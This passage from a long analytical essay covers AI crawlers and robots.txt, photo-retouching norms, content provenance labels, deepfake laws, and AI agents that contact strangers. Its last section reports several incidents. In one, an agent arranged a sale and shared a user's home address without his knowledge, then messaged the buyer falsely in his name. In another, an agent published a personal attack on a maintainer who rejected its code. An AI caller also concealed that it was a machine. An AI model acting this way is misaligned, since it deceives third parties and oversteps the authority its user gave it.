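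Later counts measure different things, but all show that restrictions are common. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that the share of reputable news sites forbidding at least one AI crawler rose from 23 per cent in September 2023 to nearly 60 per cent in May 2025. Only 9 per cent of the misinformation sites they studied forbade any, which might skew training data towards unreliable sources. Zyte, which sells web-scraping services, reported in *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt* (September 2026) that nearly four in ten of the world's top sites were closed to AI crawlers that obey robots.txt.

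### Which crawlers comply

The most careful test of whether crawlers obey robots.txt comes from Duke University. For *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) changed the file on one busy university website every two weeks. One version asked crawlers to wait 30 seconds between requests, the next asked them to stay out of all but one section of the site, and the last asked them to stay out entirely. Eight crawlers, including Google's, were exempt from the two stricter versions. The table gives the share of requests that complied for some of the crawlers that AI companies and search services run.

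| Crawler | Operator | 30-second wait | One section only | Whole site closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| GPTBot | OpenAI | 63% | 31% | 100% |
| Amazonbot | Amazon | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity | 93% | 90% | 20% |
| Applebot | Apple | 84% | 44% | 4% |
| Bytespider | ByteDance | 40% | 0% | 3% |

Across all the crawlers, compliance was 62 per cent when the file asked for a 30-second wait between requests, 31 per cent under a stricter rule and 26 per cent under a total ban. Kim and colleagues conclude that crawlers are less likely to obey strict instructions. The 62 per cent figure probably overstates obedience, since many crawlers already left 30 seconds between requests before the file asked them to. The 26 per cent figure probably understates it, because the average is weighted by requests and crawlers that obey a total ban make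 few.

Some apparent breaches may also have other explanations. Programs can falsely use a well-known crawler's name, and Kim and colleagues found signs of this. Apple's published policy has Applebot follow the instructions for Google's crawler if a file names that crawler but not Applebot. The test file allowed Google's crawler, so Applebot could enter under Apple's policy, but under RFC 9309 it should have followed the general ban.

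More recently, Abu-Fadel (2026) reported in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* that crawlers from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI made about a billion requests in 30 days to more than 50 publishers' sites, and that only 0.15 per cent were for robots.txt. Although that share is small, it amounts to about 1.5 million requests, or an average of up to 1,000 a day for each site, when one a day from each crawler would usually be enough. The figure does not show whether the crawlers then followed the file's instructions.

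The clearest refusal to follow the file concerns pages that an AI assistant fetches to answer a user's question. In the Duke test, OpenAI's program for this purpose fully obeyed the total ban. *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot* (Southern, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the program was reaching sites that had disallowed it. OpenAI reasons that a person requested the page, as someone using a browser does. The site's owner might answer that a person using a browser would have seen the advertisements. Fox says most programs of this kind now ignore the file.

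### Blocking and charging

Owners who no longer trust the file can refuse to send the page. The publisher People Inc. began blocking unknown bots by default at the start of 2026, and the number it blocked rose from 2,000 to more than 30,000, according to *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots* (Deck, 2026). But the blocks that Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues detected on news sites relied only on the name the crawler gave, so a crawler could get through by giving a false name.

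Network companies can do better because they see the same crawler on many sites. In July 2025 Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers, which turned an opt-out rule into an opt-in one for sites that kept the setting. It also started testing "pay per crawl", in which a server answers a crawler's request with a price and sends the page only if the operator agrees to pay.

Such a gatekeeper's settings can have effects that site owners do not expect. Fox warns that Cloudflare's option to block AI training also blocks the crawlers that Google, Microsoft and Apple use for search. A separate option lets owners state their objection without blocking those crawlers.

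Google is the hardest company to refuse because so many sites depend on its search engine. *Explaining Google-Extended* (Rijo, 2026) describes an instruction that keeps a site's pages out of training for Google's Gemini models but not out of the AI answers in its search results. Site owners who needed search traffic therefore had little choice about appearing in those answers. *Google reacts to UK order with a Search Console AI opt-out toggle* (PPC Land) reports that by June 2026 Britain's competition regulator had imposed a binding requirement on Google, which was testing a way for sites to opt out of the answers.

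Large publishers can bargain by refusing permission to crawlers. In May 2026 Dow Jones, which owns The Wall Street Journal, changed its robots.txt files to forbid every crawler it had not approved. The Journal's list of more than 60 approved bots includes three from OpenAI, which has a licensing deal worth over $250 million with Dow Jones's parent company. Deck quotes a Dow Jones executive saying that "the old norms are no longer working". Only about 2 per cent of 1,000 leading English-language publishers' sites forbid all bots by default. A small site has little to bargain with, since an AI company would hardly notice its absence.

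### What courts have made of the file

American courts have given robots.txt little legal force of its own. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a federal judge in California ordered a price-comparison service to stop crawling eBay without permission. The service had ignored eBay's robots.txt, but the judge based the order on the service's use of eBay's servers, to which it sent about 100,000 requests a day.

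Copyright owners have also sued under a law that bans bypassing technical measures that control access to their work. In *Healthcare Advocates v. Harding* (2007), a federal judge in Pennsylvania accepted that the file could be such a measure where an archive had agreed to honour it, but found that the defendants had not bypassed it. In December 2025 a federal judge in New York rejected a similar claim by the publisher Ziff Davis against OpenAI, comparing the file to a sign asking visitors to keep off the grass. The ruling did not decide whether copying the pages infringed copyright, but it gives owners another reason to block crawlers, because a company that breaks through a real barrier is easier to sue.

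European law gives a refusal more weight. The European Union's 2019 copyright directive lets companies copy lawfully accessible works for data mining unless the owner has reserved the right. For online material, the reservation must be machine-readable. Companies that sign the copyright chapter of the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to following robots.txt. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic signed, while Meta declined.

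### A shared way to refuse training

An owner may be willing to let a search engine copy a page but not to let anyone train a model on it, and the original file has no way to express this. Gary Illyes of Google, one of Koster's co-authors, says the standard covers crawling and not how anyone uses the content (Southern, 2026, *Google's Illyes*). *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP* (Illyes and Thomson, 2025) proposed adding such preferences to the file. The IETF group working on this had meant to submit its list of standard terms for publication by August 2026, but was still working in November.

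Four companies went ahead with a shared opt-out from AI training. On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI said they would honour a single instruction, `User-Agent: __usage_ai-training`, that lets a site forbid training by every participating company. An Anthropic engineer had written the draft, and the company was already building support for it. *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Microsoft will start honouring it on 1 February 2027 and Google early that year. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* promises support "in the coming months" and calls the effort voluntary. Meta has not committed to honouring the instruction.

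Under the new instruction, publishers no longer have to name each company's crawler, but companies still treat a publisher that gives no instruction as having given permission. Alex Springer of SPUR, a coalition that works on standards for publishers, objects to that default and to the companies' decision to act before the IETF had finished its review. Paul Bannister of Raptive, quoted by Abu-Fadel, called the instruction "window dressing" because the companies have not promised to stop buying material from other firms that scrape the web. A company could therefore keep its own crawler off a page and still train on a copy that another firm had scraped.

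## Photo manipulation: strict in newsrooms, loose elsewhere

Photo-editing software has affected norms unevenly because the people who use it belong to groups that expect different things of a picture. A news photographer who digitally removes a pimple from a politician's chin can lose their job. Fashion retouchers remove pimples as part of their work, and someone who does the same to a holiday picture will probably face no criticism.

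### How news photography got its rules

Photographers altered pictures long before computers, but the argument about digital alteration began with National Geographic's cover of February 1982. To fit Gordon Gahan's horizontal picture of the pyramids at Giza on a vertical cover, the magazine used early digital equipment to move two pyramids closer together. Its editor said the photographer could have got the same view by standing a few feet to one side. Critics answered that readers trusted the magazine to show places as they were, and the magazine later called the change a mistake.

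In 1991 the National Press Photographers Association, the main American professional body, adopted a statement that it was wrong to alter a photograph's content in any way that deceived the public. This industry code left room for argument about what counted as deception.

In June 1994, Time and Newsweek put the same police photograph of O.J. Simpson, the former football star charged with two murders, on their covers. Newsweek printed it unaltered, but Time's illustrator had darkened it, and anyone at a news-stand could compare the two. Critics accused Time of making a black man look more sinister. Its managing editor denied any racial intention but conceded that readers could not tell at once that the cover was an illustration based on a photograph, thereby accepting that Time had a duty to tell them.

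Reuters had a worse case in August 2006, during the war between Israel and Hezbollah. Adnan Hajj, a Lebanese freelance photographer, used Photoshop to copy parts of a smoke cloud over Beirut and make it look thicker and darker. Bloggers noticed the repeating pattern within a day. Reuters withdrew the picture, and then another in which Hajj had added flares beneath an Israeli jet. It stopped working with him and removed all 920 of his pictures from sale. Hajj said he had only been trying to remove dust marks from the smoke picture.

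Agencies now rely on rules that leave less room for argument. The Associated Press (AP) lets photographers crop a picture, adjust its tones within limits and remove dust spots. They may not add or remove anything else, or even correct red eyes. In 2015 Reuters told freelances to send only the versions of pictures saved by the camera, not ones they had processed from raw files, which hold the unprocessed data from the camera's sensor. Editors can compare two files to see whether an object has been removed, whereas they may disagree about whether a change deceives anyone.

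### What a photographer stands to lose

News photographers work under their own names for employers who can dismiss them, and sell pictures through agencies that talk to each other. Narciso Contreras shared a Pulitzer Prize in 2013 for the AP's pictures of the war in Syria. In a later picture, he edited a colleague's video camera out of a corner of the frame. When he admitted this in January 2014, the AP cut its ties with him and withdrew almost 500 of his pictures, although its review found no other alterations.

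The restraint condition explains why such a norm holds. Removing the camera made the picture slightly tidier, but the photographer lost a job and a reputation over it. Discovery is also fairly likely, because rival photographers often cover the same event and an editor can ask for the original file.

Photo contests also check for manipulation. World Press Photo, the best-known international competition, compares late-round entries with the original files. In 2010 it disqualified a prizewinner who had removed part of a foot from the background. In 2015 it disqualified about a fifth of the pictures that had reached the second-to-last round, up from 8 per cent a year earlier. These figures may overstate how many professionals ignored the norm, because the contest's standard was stricter than everyday practice and contestants have more reason than most photographers to perfect a picture. The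 contest also excluded pictures darkened so heavily that details disappeared, for example.

The expectation that newspapers won't alter news photographs meets the four-part test for a norm. Editors and photographers share it, most photographers comply even when a small change would improve a picture, colleagues and readers respond to breaches, and it has lasted for decades without a law. No American or British statute specifically forbids a newspaper to alter a news photograph, although a doctored picture that damages someone's reputation can lead to a lawsuit.

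### The Princess of Wales

The agencies' most prominent recent enforcement was against an outside supplier, Kensington Palace. On 10 March 2024 the palace released a photograph of the Princess of Wales with her three children, the first official picture of her since an operation in January. Her absence had led to intense speculation. Within hours, people online pointed out flaws in the photograph, including a sleeve that did not line up with Princess Charlotte's hand.

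That evening the AP, Reuters, AFP and Getty Images told their customers to stop using the picture. The next day the princess apologised and said that, like many amateur photographers, she occasionally experimented with editing. AFP's global news director said the agency no longer regarded the palace as a trusted source. He added that AFP's earlier withdrawals for manipulation had involved the state news agencies of North Korea and Iran.

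The princess was following the norm for family pictures, and the agencies were enforcing the one for news. They needed to show only that the picture had been altered after it was taken, not that she meant to deceive anyone. They had power as gatekeepers because a single notice from them reaches thousands of newsrooms. The episode also exposed a weakness in their checks, since they had distributed the picture before examining it closely. Getty later found that an earlier palace photograph, of Elizabeth II with her grandchildren and great-grandchildren, had also been edited. News photographers normally risk their reputation and livelihood if they alter a picture, but people who supply handouts do not.

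### Figures in scientific papers

Scientists also publish under their own names and work for employers who care about fraud. In biology, many results are pictures, such as the dark bands that show how much of a protein a sample contains. In 2002 the Journal of Cell Biology began checking the figures in every accepted paper. Its rule is as strict as a news agency's and forbids authors to enhance, obscure, move, remove or introduce any specific feature.

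About a quarter of accepted papers had at least one figure that broke the guidelines and had to be remade. The journal found fraud in only about 1 per cent. Most offenders had apparently tidied up their pictures as they would for a slide, which suggests that biologists had no clear shared expectation about editing images until journals wrote one down.

The best measurement of the wider literature is *The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications*, by Elisabeth Bik, Arturo Casadevall and Ferric Fang (2016). Bik searched 20,621 papers, published in 40 journals between 1995 and 2014, for pictures that appeared twice but supposedly showed different experiments. Her co-authors confirmed problems in 782 papers, or 3.8 per cent. In at least half of these, the copies had been shifted, rotated or altered in ways that suggested intent. The rate ranged from 0.3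 per cent in the Journal of Cell Biology to more than 12 per cent in a cancer journal. Journals differ in other ways too, but that gap is consistent with screening having worked.

Later screening suggests that 3.8 per cent was an underestimate. Bik and colleagues (2018) examined 960 papers from the journal Molecular and Cellular Biology and found duplications in 59 (6.1 per cent). The journal corrected 41 of them and retracted five, which again suggests that most cases were mistakes. It also checked 83 accepted papers before publication and found problems in 12. Fixing a problem took its staff about half an hour before publication and six hours afterwards.

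Software has since made the search faster. In 2023 the biologist Sholto David reported inappropriate duplications in 115 (16 per cent) of the 715 papers with relevant images in the journal Toxicology Reports. An automated tool worked two to three times as fast and flagged dozens of papers with duplications that he had missed. The Science family of journals adopted a similar tool in January 2024. All these methods look for copies, so they will not catch a figure that an AI model has generated from scratch.

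The penalties in science are serious but slow. Five years after Bik reported the 782 papers to the journals, most had been neither corrected nor retracted. Volunteers like Bik often do the checking, and until recently they got little for it except hostility. That has begun to change in the United States, where the law lets people who expose false claims for government money receive a share of what the government recovers. In December 2025 the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, a Harvard-affiliated hospital, agreed to pay $15 million to settle a case David had brought over manipulated images in its research, and he received about $2.6 million.

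### Why advertisers and friends do not disclose

Advertisers did not develop a norm of disclosing retouching, although most viewers know it happens. That general knowledge does not help viewers judge a particular picture. In an experiment described in *Altered Images*, more than half of the participants failed to notice that a portrait had whiter teeth and fewer wrinkles than the original. Many of those who did notice could not identify what had changed. Participants who believed manipulation was common were no better at spotting it.

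Advertising also lacks the usual ways of catching a news photographer who alters a picture. Nobody else photographed the model that day, and the advertiser keeps the original. The client, the magazine and the retoucher all gain from the finished picture, so none of them has a reason to object. If only one advertiser disclosed its retouching, its pictures would look less honest than its rivals' unlabelled ones.

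The firms most willing to disclose are therefore those with nothing to hide. In 2018, for example, the American pharmacy chain CVS introduced a mark for beauty pictures that had not been materially altered. Similarly, the operators of weather bots readily accept an "Automated" label.

Older rules still apply when retouching misrepresents the product. In 2011 Britain's Advertising Standards Authority, which the industry funds, banned two L'Oréal make-up advertisements because the company could not show that the results came from the make-up rather than editing.

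The existing norm for personal photographs discourages disclosing edits. People have long expected a portrait to flatter its subject, and a friend who points out a smoothed chin seems ruder than the person who smoothed it. Dating profiles are probably a partial exception, since a stranger relies on the picture and will eventually see the person.

### Laws that require a label

Some governments have required advertisers to disclose when they have retouched bodies, mainly out of concern about eating disorders and body image. *Changing the course of comorbid eating disorders and depression* calls Israel's law, passed in 2012, the most far-reaching of the early efforts because it also banned models with a body mass index below 18.5.

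| | Israel | France | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | January 2013 | October 2017 | July 2022 |
| What requires a label | Editing that makes a model look thinner | Editing that makes a body look thinner or fuller | Any change to a person's body shape, size or skin |
| Label | A notice covering at least 7% of the advertisement | The words "Photographie retouchée" | A standard mark covering about 7% of the picture |
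| Penalty | Civil lawsuits | Fines of up to €37,500 or 30% of the advertising cost | Administrative fines |

The Norwegian Consumer Authority, which enforces the Norwegian law, requires a label even for the removal of a single pimple. Make-up, lighting and cosmetic treatment before the shot need no label. An advertiser may therefore cover a model's spots with make-up and publish the picture unlabelled, but must label it if a retoucher removes the same spots afterwards, even though viewers would see much the same face.

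Norway's law places the burden of proof on the advertiser. If the authority suspects retouching, the advertiser must show that there was none, so the authority recommends keeping all original files. This gives the regulator much the same evidence that a photography contest has.

Enforcement has still been light. According to headlines in Kom24, a Norwegian trade publication, officials made only two inspections in just over three years and punished nobody, although the authority believes the rules have a preventive effect. CORQ, which covers influencer marketing, wrote after the law took effect that very little seemed to have changed. An influencer who admits to smoothing her skin in a foundation advertisement damages her credibility. Kom24 also reports that the labeling duty does not cover AI-generated people, so an advertiser can avoid the label by using one instead of a real model.

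Labels also do little for the viewers they are meant to protect. York University's *Disclaimers on retouched photos don’t solve problem of negative body image* (2019) summarises a review in which 11 studies found that disclaimers did not reduce women's dissatisfaction after they saw pictures of thin models, while three found a medium benefit. Some labels did harm, as women who already restricted their eating ate less after seeing a picture with a warning than after seeing it without one.

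Attention may explain part of this. In *Reality check*, Bury, Tiggemann and Slater (2013) tracked the eyes of sixty women looking at fashion advertisements. The women noticed the labels, and the recordings suggested that a label naming a body part directed their gaze to that part, although the total time they spent looking at each area did not differ.

These studies test only how labels affect viewers. Labels might still persuade advertisers to retouch less, which is one of Norway's aims, but two inspections cannot show whether they have. Denmark considered a similar law in October 2024, but Plesner's *Labelling proposal for retouched advertising images and commercials rejected* reports that it did not pass.

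### Signing the history of an image

Newsrooms and contests had relied on original photographs as evidence, but image generators can make a picture without one. The industry's main answer is to attach a record to each file showing where it came from. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes the standard for these records, which it calls Content Credentials.

1. A camera, editing program or AI image generator creates a list of statements about the picture, such as when and how someone made it, and whether AI was involved.
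2. It calculates a hash, a short code derived from the file's contents. Changing the contents changes the hash.
3. It signs the statements and the hash with a secret digital key, and usually stores the result inside the file.
4. An editing program that supports the standard adds a new signed record of each change.
5. A viewer's software recalculates the hash, checks the signature with a public key and looks up the signer on a list of trusted ones.

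If somebody changes the picture with a program that doesn't support the standard, the hash no longer matches. A valid credential shows that the record is intact and comes from the signer, but not that the picture is true. Someone could print a fake, photograph the print with a signing camera, and get a genuine credential for the photograph.

*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) argues that some of the standard's promoters have overstated what it does. It also finds that the standard allows some parts of a file to be left out of the hash, so changes to those parts go undetected.

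Removing the signed record is easier than forging it, since taking a screenshot is enough to lose it. C2PA's remedy is an invisible watermark, a pattern in the picture itself that software can use to find a stored copy of the record. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), a report on such methods, concludes that watermarks withstand more changes than the signed record does.

### What happens when someone uploads the file

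For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters made a video with OpenAI's video generator Sora, confirmed it carried Content Credentials, and posted it on eight platforms. All eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was altered or synthetic, in a description users had to click to see. Google, Meta and Microsoft, which own several of these platforms, sit on the steering committee of the coalition behind Content Credentials.

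A platform can also read the data before discarding it and display its own label. Indicator, a publication about online deception, posted 516 AI images and videos on five platforms in autumn 2025, and the platforms labelled 169 of them. In its second audit, in March 2026, LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67 per cent, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Every platform except Instagram had improved, but these were easy cases because the posts came from well-known generators whose makers had promised to mark their output.

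Part of the failure is that companies use different standards. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets standards for the news industry, says that OpenAI and Google use C2PA data, while Meta writes a simpler IPTC tag. Instagram seems to look only for the tag and LinkedIn only for C2PA. Pinterest reads both, but not the version of C2PA that Google uses.

Genuine photographs rarely carry credentials. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* reports that a mid-2026 check of 6,845 images, mostly from news sites, found only 15 with C2PA data. OpenAI had signed six of those, and four were on IPTC's own site.

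This limits what viewers can conclude from a missing credential, much as the number of ordinary callers who hid their numbers determined what a hidden number meant. Let *s* be the share of images that are synthetic, *m* the share of synthetic images that still carry a mark, and *c* the share of genuine images that carry credentials. The chance that an unmarked image is synthetic is

*s*(1 − *m*) / (*s*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *s*)(1 − *c*)).

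The table assumes, for illustration, that a tenth of images are synthetic and a third of those still carry a mark.

| Genuine images with credentials | Chance that an unmarked image is synthetic |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | 7% |
| 95% | 60% |

At present, viewers can infer almost nothing from a missing mark. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that removing the data will have a downside only when people treat its absence as suspicious, which would require almost every picture to have it. C2PA does not want unsigned pictures to become second-class, and for good reason, since a witness with an old phone would then look like a forger. Credentials do help the publishers that use them. In an experiment reported in *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in Digital News Platforms Across Western Countries* (Trattner, Forstner and colleagues, 2026), readers found news images with provenance labels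 more credible and trusted the source more.

### Sexual images and the TAKE IT DOWN Act

A label does not protect a woman whose face somebody has put on a naked body, because the picture can humiliate her even if everyone knows it is false. Few people defend the practice, but disapproval offers little protection because the makers are often anonymous and the harm occurs as soon as the picture spreads. In October 2023 a classmate used an AI tool to make such pictures of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Texas, and other girls. Some stayed on Snapchat for almost nine months, until a senator's office intervened.

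The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, made it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including realistic AI forgeries. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. Since 19 May 2026, platforms that host users' posts have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The FTC enforces this duty.

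The law thus gives the victim a remedy even when nobody can identify the culprit. Civil liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation objected that the short deadline encourages platforms to delete pictures before checking them, and that the act gives people no way to appeal when their lawful pictures are removed. Someone could abuse the act as the Church of Scientology abused cancel messages on Usenet.

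### The European duty to mark and label

The European Union has gone furthest in requiring disclosure. Article 50 of its AI Act, which also requires chatbots to tell people they are dealing with an AI, has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that the article places separate duties on companies that supply AI systems and on those who use them professionally.

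Suppliers must ensure that synthetic images, audio, video and text carry a mark that software can read. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Professional users must label deepfakes, which the act defines as AI-made or AI-altered content that resembles real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. People must be able to see or hear the label without special tools, so the hidden mark is not enough. Evident satire, fiction or art still needs a label, but it can be one that does not spoil the work.

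The law mostly leaves ordinary retouching to the older norms. Suppliers need not mark the output of tools that only assist with standard editing. The law does not cover people acting privately, even if they make a deepfake and post it on social media. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, and national authorities do most of the enforcing.

Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code, which about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. The European Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. A firm that prefers another method has to prove that the method is adequate. As with the American funeral homes, the industry code works alongside a legal duty.

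The EU also decided that disclosure was not enough for sexual images. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) describes a ban, in force since 2 December, on AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. It covers tools built for this purpose and general tools that predictably produce such images because they lack reasonable safeguards. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of turnover. The American law applies to the person who publishes the picture and the platform that hosts it, while the European ban also applies to the company that supplies the tool.

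Article 50 does not itself require social networks to preserve the marks in uploaded files, although the audits found most of them disappearing there. A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, lists prominent marking of deepfakes among the measures that the largest platforms may have to take against serious risks. From January 2027, California will require large platforms to show users the provenance data they detect, and will bar them from knowingly stripping it where keeping it is technically feasible.

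## AI agents that contact other people: conduct and norms so far

Labels and credentials tell people about a picture, but AI agents also raise the question of disclosure in live dealings, because an agent can write to strangers, call them, agree on a price and answer their questions. These strangers are third parties, meaning they are neither the agent's user nor its developer. Like the households that telemarketers called, most of them never chose to be involved.

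Governments have so far left most of the conduct of AI agents that contact other people to existing law and to the companies that make the agents, apart from disclosure rules such as the European Union's. The evidence on the results comes from 2025 and 2026 and includes several single incidents, but it is enough to test the premises of agreement, attribution, penalty and timing.

### What people expect an agent to disclose

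Most people want to know when they are dealing with a machine. In a 2024 survey by Salesforce, a company that sells AI agents to businesses, 72 per cent of consumers said it was important to know whether they were communicating with an AI agent. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 76 per cent of Americans thought it extremely or very important to be able to tell whether pictures, videos and text came from AI or from people. Just over half had little or no confidence that they could tell the difference.

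These answers are weaker evidence of a norm than they look. They record what respondents want for themselves, but a norm in Bicchieri's sense also depends on what people think others expect of them. Respondents also answered as recipients. Someone who wants every caller's agent to disclose that it is an AI may not want their own agent to do so, particularly if they have heard how badly customers treat chatbots that do.

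A group of large banks has published principles for purchases that AI agents make. The first, quoted in *Does Meta's Muse AI Agent try to pretend it's human?* (Loosemore, 2026), is that everyone involved should know when an AI agent is helping with a transaction and on whose behalf it is acting. Banks have a practical reason to want this, since they have to sort out disputed payments.

Perplexity, which makes the AI browser Comet, argues much as OpenAI does that an assistant fetching a page for a user works "just like a human assistant". But Amazon threatened legal action against Perplexity because Comet did not identify itself as an agent. Amazon has since blocked Muse, a personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026.

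Marx described this kind of dispute, in which two plausible comparisons lead to different rules. People should deal with an agent as they would with its employer if it resembles a secretary, but may reasonably refuse it if it resembles an automatic dialler. The comparison with a secretary does not support silence, however, because a secretary who rings a restaurant normally says who the booking is for.

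Norms for personal agents may be easier to agree on than norms for spam were, because people who use these agents will also hear from other people's agents and so have an interest in rules that work for both sides. Early telephone users were in a similar position because they both made and received calls, but hardly any recipients of spam ever sent it. Companies whose agents make sales calls but never receive any do not share this interest.

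### How agents identify themselves

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, published in February 2026, Staufer, Feng and colleagues provide the fullest survey of what agents disclose. From 95 candidates, they chose 30 widely used agents that could act with little supervision, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code and Comet. They looked for 45 pieces of information about each agent, using only what was public on 31 December 2025. They then gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, and four companies sent substantive comments.

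| Finding | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI | 21 |
| Publish a stable name and network addresses by which websites can recognise them | 7 |
| Use a browser's name and home or local network addresses, as a person's browser would | 6 |
| No clear statement on robots.txt, tests for humans or how they reach websites | 16 |

The researchers read documents and did not test the agents, so some of the 21 agents counted in the first figure may disclose what they are even though their makers have not documented it. The six agents documented as looking like ordinary browsers are stronger evidence of concealment. At least 17 of the agents appear in neither the second row nor the third, and websites have no published way to recognise them.

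Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests to websites cryptographically, much as telephone companies sign calls. By contrast, the company behind Browser Use advertised that the agent could get past systems designed to stop bots and browse "like a human".

Platforms that let businesses build their own agents generally leave disclosure to the business. A customer who writes to a shop may reach an agent that uses one company's model, runs on another company's platform, and follows the shop's instructions. Any of the three could disclose that the agent is an AI, but each can reasonably think another is responsible for doing so.

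Muse came out too late to be included in the Index. In September 2026 Loosemore, who runs a website that gives British households their rubbish collection dates, had a friend in the United States ask Muse to look up a date. The site offers two connections designed for software, but Muse used the ordinary web pages and did not declare that it was an agent. This was one informal trial, and reading a public timetable harms nobody, but it illustrates how little a site owner can see about visitors.

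### Four encounters

In the best-documented case of an agent causing trouble for a third party, Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, advertised a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace in late September 2026 and let the AI agent Muse handle the buyers as an experiment. According to *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house* (Sataua, 2026), Muse accepted an offer, agreed to a pickup and gave the buyer Robb's home address, all without his knowledge.

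Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says*, gives the times from a message that Muse later sent Robb. The buyer reached the building at about 9:15 p.m. and sent several messages. At 9:27 Muse replied "Yep I'm here!" from Robb's account, although Robb was not available. The buyer left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating. Muse then apologized to the buyer, again from Robb's account.

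Meta and Robb disagree about permission. David Singleton, who works on Muse, said that earlier investigations of similar reports had consistently found Muse following direct instructions and asking for permission correctly. Robb says it did not ask him about the sale until the buyer was already there. Even if Meta is right, a permission prompt protects only the seller. Every message came from Robb's account, so the buyer had good reason to think Robb had written them. Marx observed of automated callers that a machine cannot meaningfully apologise. Muse apologised in Robb's name before Robb knew there was anything to apologise for.

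Some agents disclose that they are AI. Kgomo's *When the Senders Are Machines* describes an email of 8 September 2026 from "Christopher", which offered to write a paid memo on how to market Kgomo's publishing tool. Christopher disclosed that it was an AI and ended the email with "no is a complete answer". The email came through iLands, a service whose agents can have email addresses and contact people. Eight days earlier, the founder of a software company, DB Pro, had published two similar approaches, one of which offered a research brief for $20. Both senders also disclosed that they were AI.

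Kgomo welcomed the disclosure but still did not know who had decided to write to him or who would be responsible if something went wrong. He argues that an agent should also disclose whose authority it is acting on, what that authority allows, and how to reach someone who can stop it. This is more than most disclosure laws require, and closer to the expectations of telephone users in 1900, who wanted a stranger to give a name and the purpose of the call.

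These emails may not count as spam, since spam is bulk mail and each of these addressed one person's product. But they may have a similar effect. Suppose an agent spends 2 cents researching and sending each tailored email, and each brief sells for $20 with no other costs. The sender breaks even if one recipient in 1,000 buys. If each recipient spends a minute deciding whether the offer is any good, that one sale takes up nearly 17 hours of other people's time. Tailoring makes this worse, because a relevant message takes longer to dismiss than an advertisement for pills.

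Mail providers' rules for bulk senders may do little to limit AI agents, because an agent that sends a few dozen careful emails a day stays far below the volume threshold, unless many agents send from one platform's domain.

In Australia, by contrast, an AI caller reportedly did not disclose at first that it was a machine. ADM+S Centre's *AI cold-calling “real estate assistant” raises issues of consent, trust and transparency* (2026) recounts how a caller named "Daniel" rang an ABC Radio host in Brisbane and tried to talk to her about selling property. She took several minutes to realise that it was an AI. By her account, it also did not disclose at first that it was recording the call, although Australian law generally requires people to announce a recording beforehand. Jean Burgess, a researcher at the centre, said that such systems can be instructed to stay in role and steer the conversation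 back to the sale. A direct question may therefore not get a straight answer.

The fourth encounter, in February 2026, was hostile. An agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted code to the open-source charting library Matplotlib. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it because the project wanted a human to take responsibility for such contributions. The agent then published a blog post that attacked him by name, speculated about his motives and accused him of prejudice against AI. It later posted an apology. The agent had never hidden that it was an AI, but nobody could tell who was running it. Its operator eventually came forward anonymously.

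Disclosing that a machine wrote a message is only part of attribution. The recipients of the emails and the blog post knew that a machine had written the words, but they had no person or company to hold responsible. Wikipedia's editors had the same difficulty with TomWikiAssist.

### Who bears the cost

The buyer in Toronto penalised the breach, as a wronged party is supposed to do under a working norm. But the penalty fell on Robb, although Meta had decided how readily Muse would agree to a sale. Marketplace, which Meta also owns, has no rating for the agent that handled the sale.

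The restraint condition can take account of this. If only a share *s* of the loss *L* reaches the developer, the norm restrains the developer only if

*G* < *p* × *s* × *L*.

Suppose, for illustration, that skipping a confirmation step is worth 5 cents a sale to the developer because users find the agent more convenient. One sale in a hundred ends in a bad rating, which costs the seller $10. If a tenth of that cost reaches the developer, through users who give up on the product, the developer expects to lose 1 cent a sale and leaves the step out. If the whole cost reached the developer, it would expect to lose 10 cents a sale and would add the step. Buyers are equally annoyed and willing to respond in both cases.

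Publicity can raise *s*, as it did for Google after the Duplex demonstration. Robb had an audience, his post about Muse spread widely, and Meta contacted him. Most people let down by an agent don't have such an audience. The buyer also loses little from a wasted trip, so he has little reason to find out which company's software sent him there.

Amazon's block is a heavier penalty because it takes away something Muse's users want. But it works only against agents that a site can detect, so it gives makers of undetected agents a reason to keep them hidden. Amazon also has its own interest in blocking agents, since one that compares shops for a customer may send the customer elsewhere.

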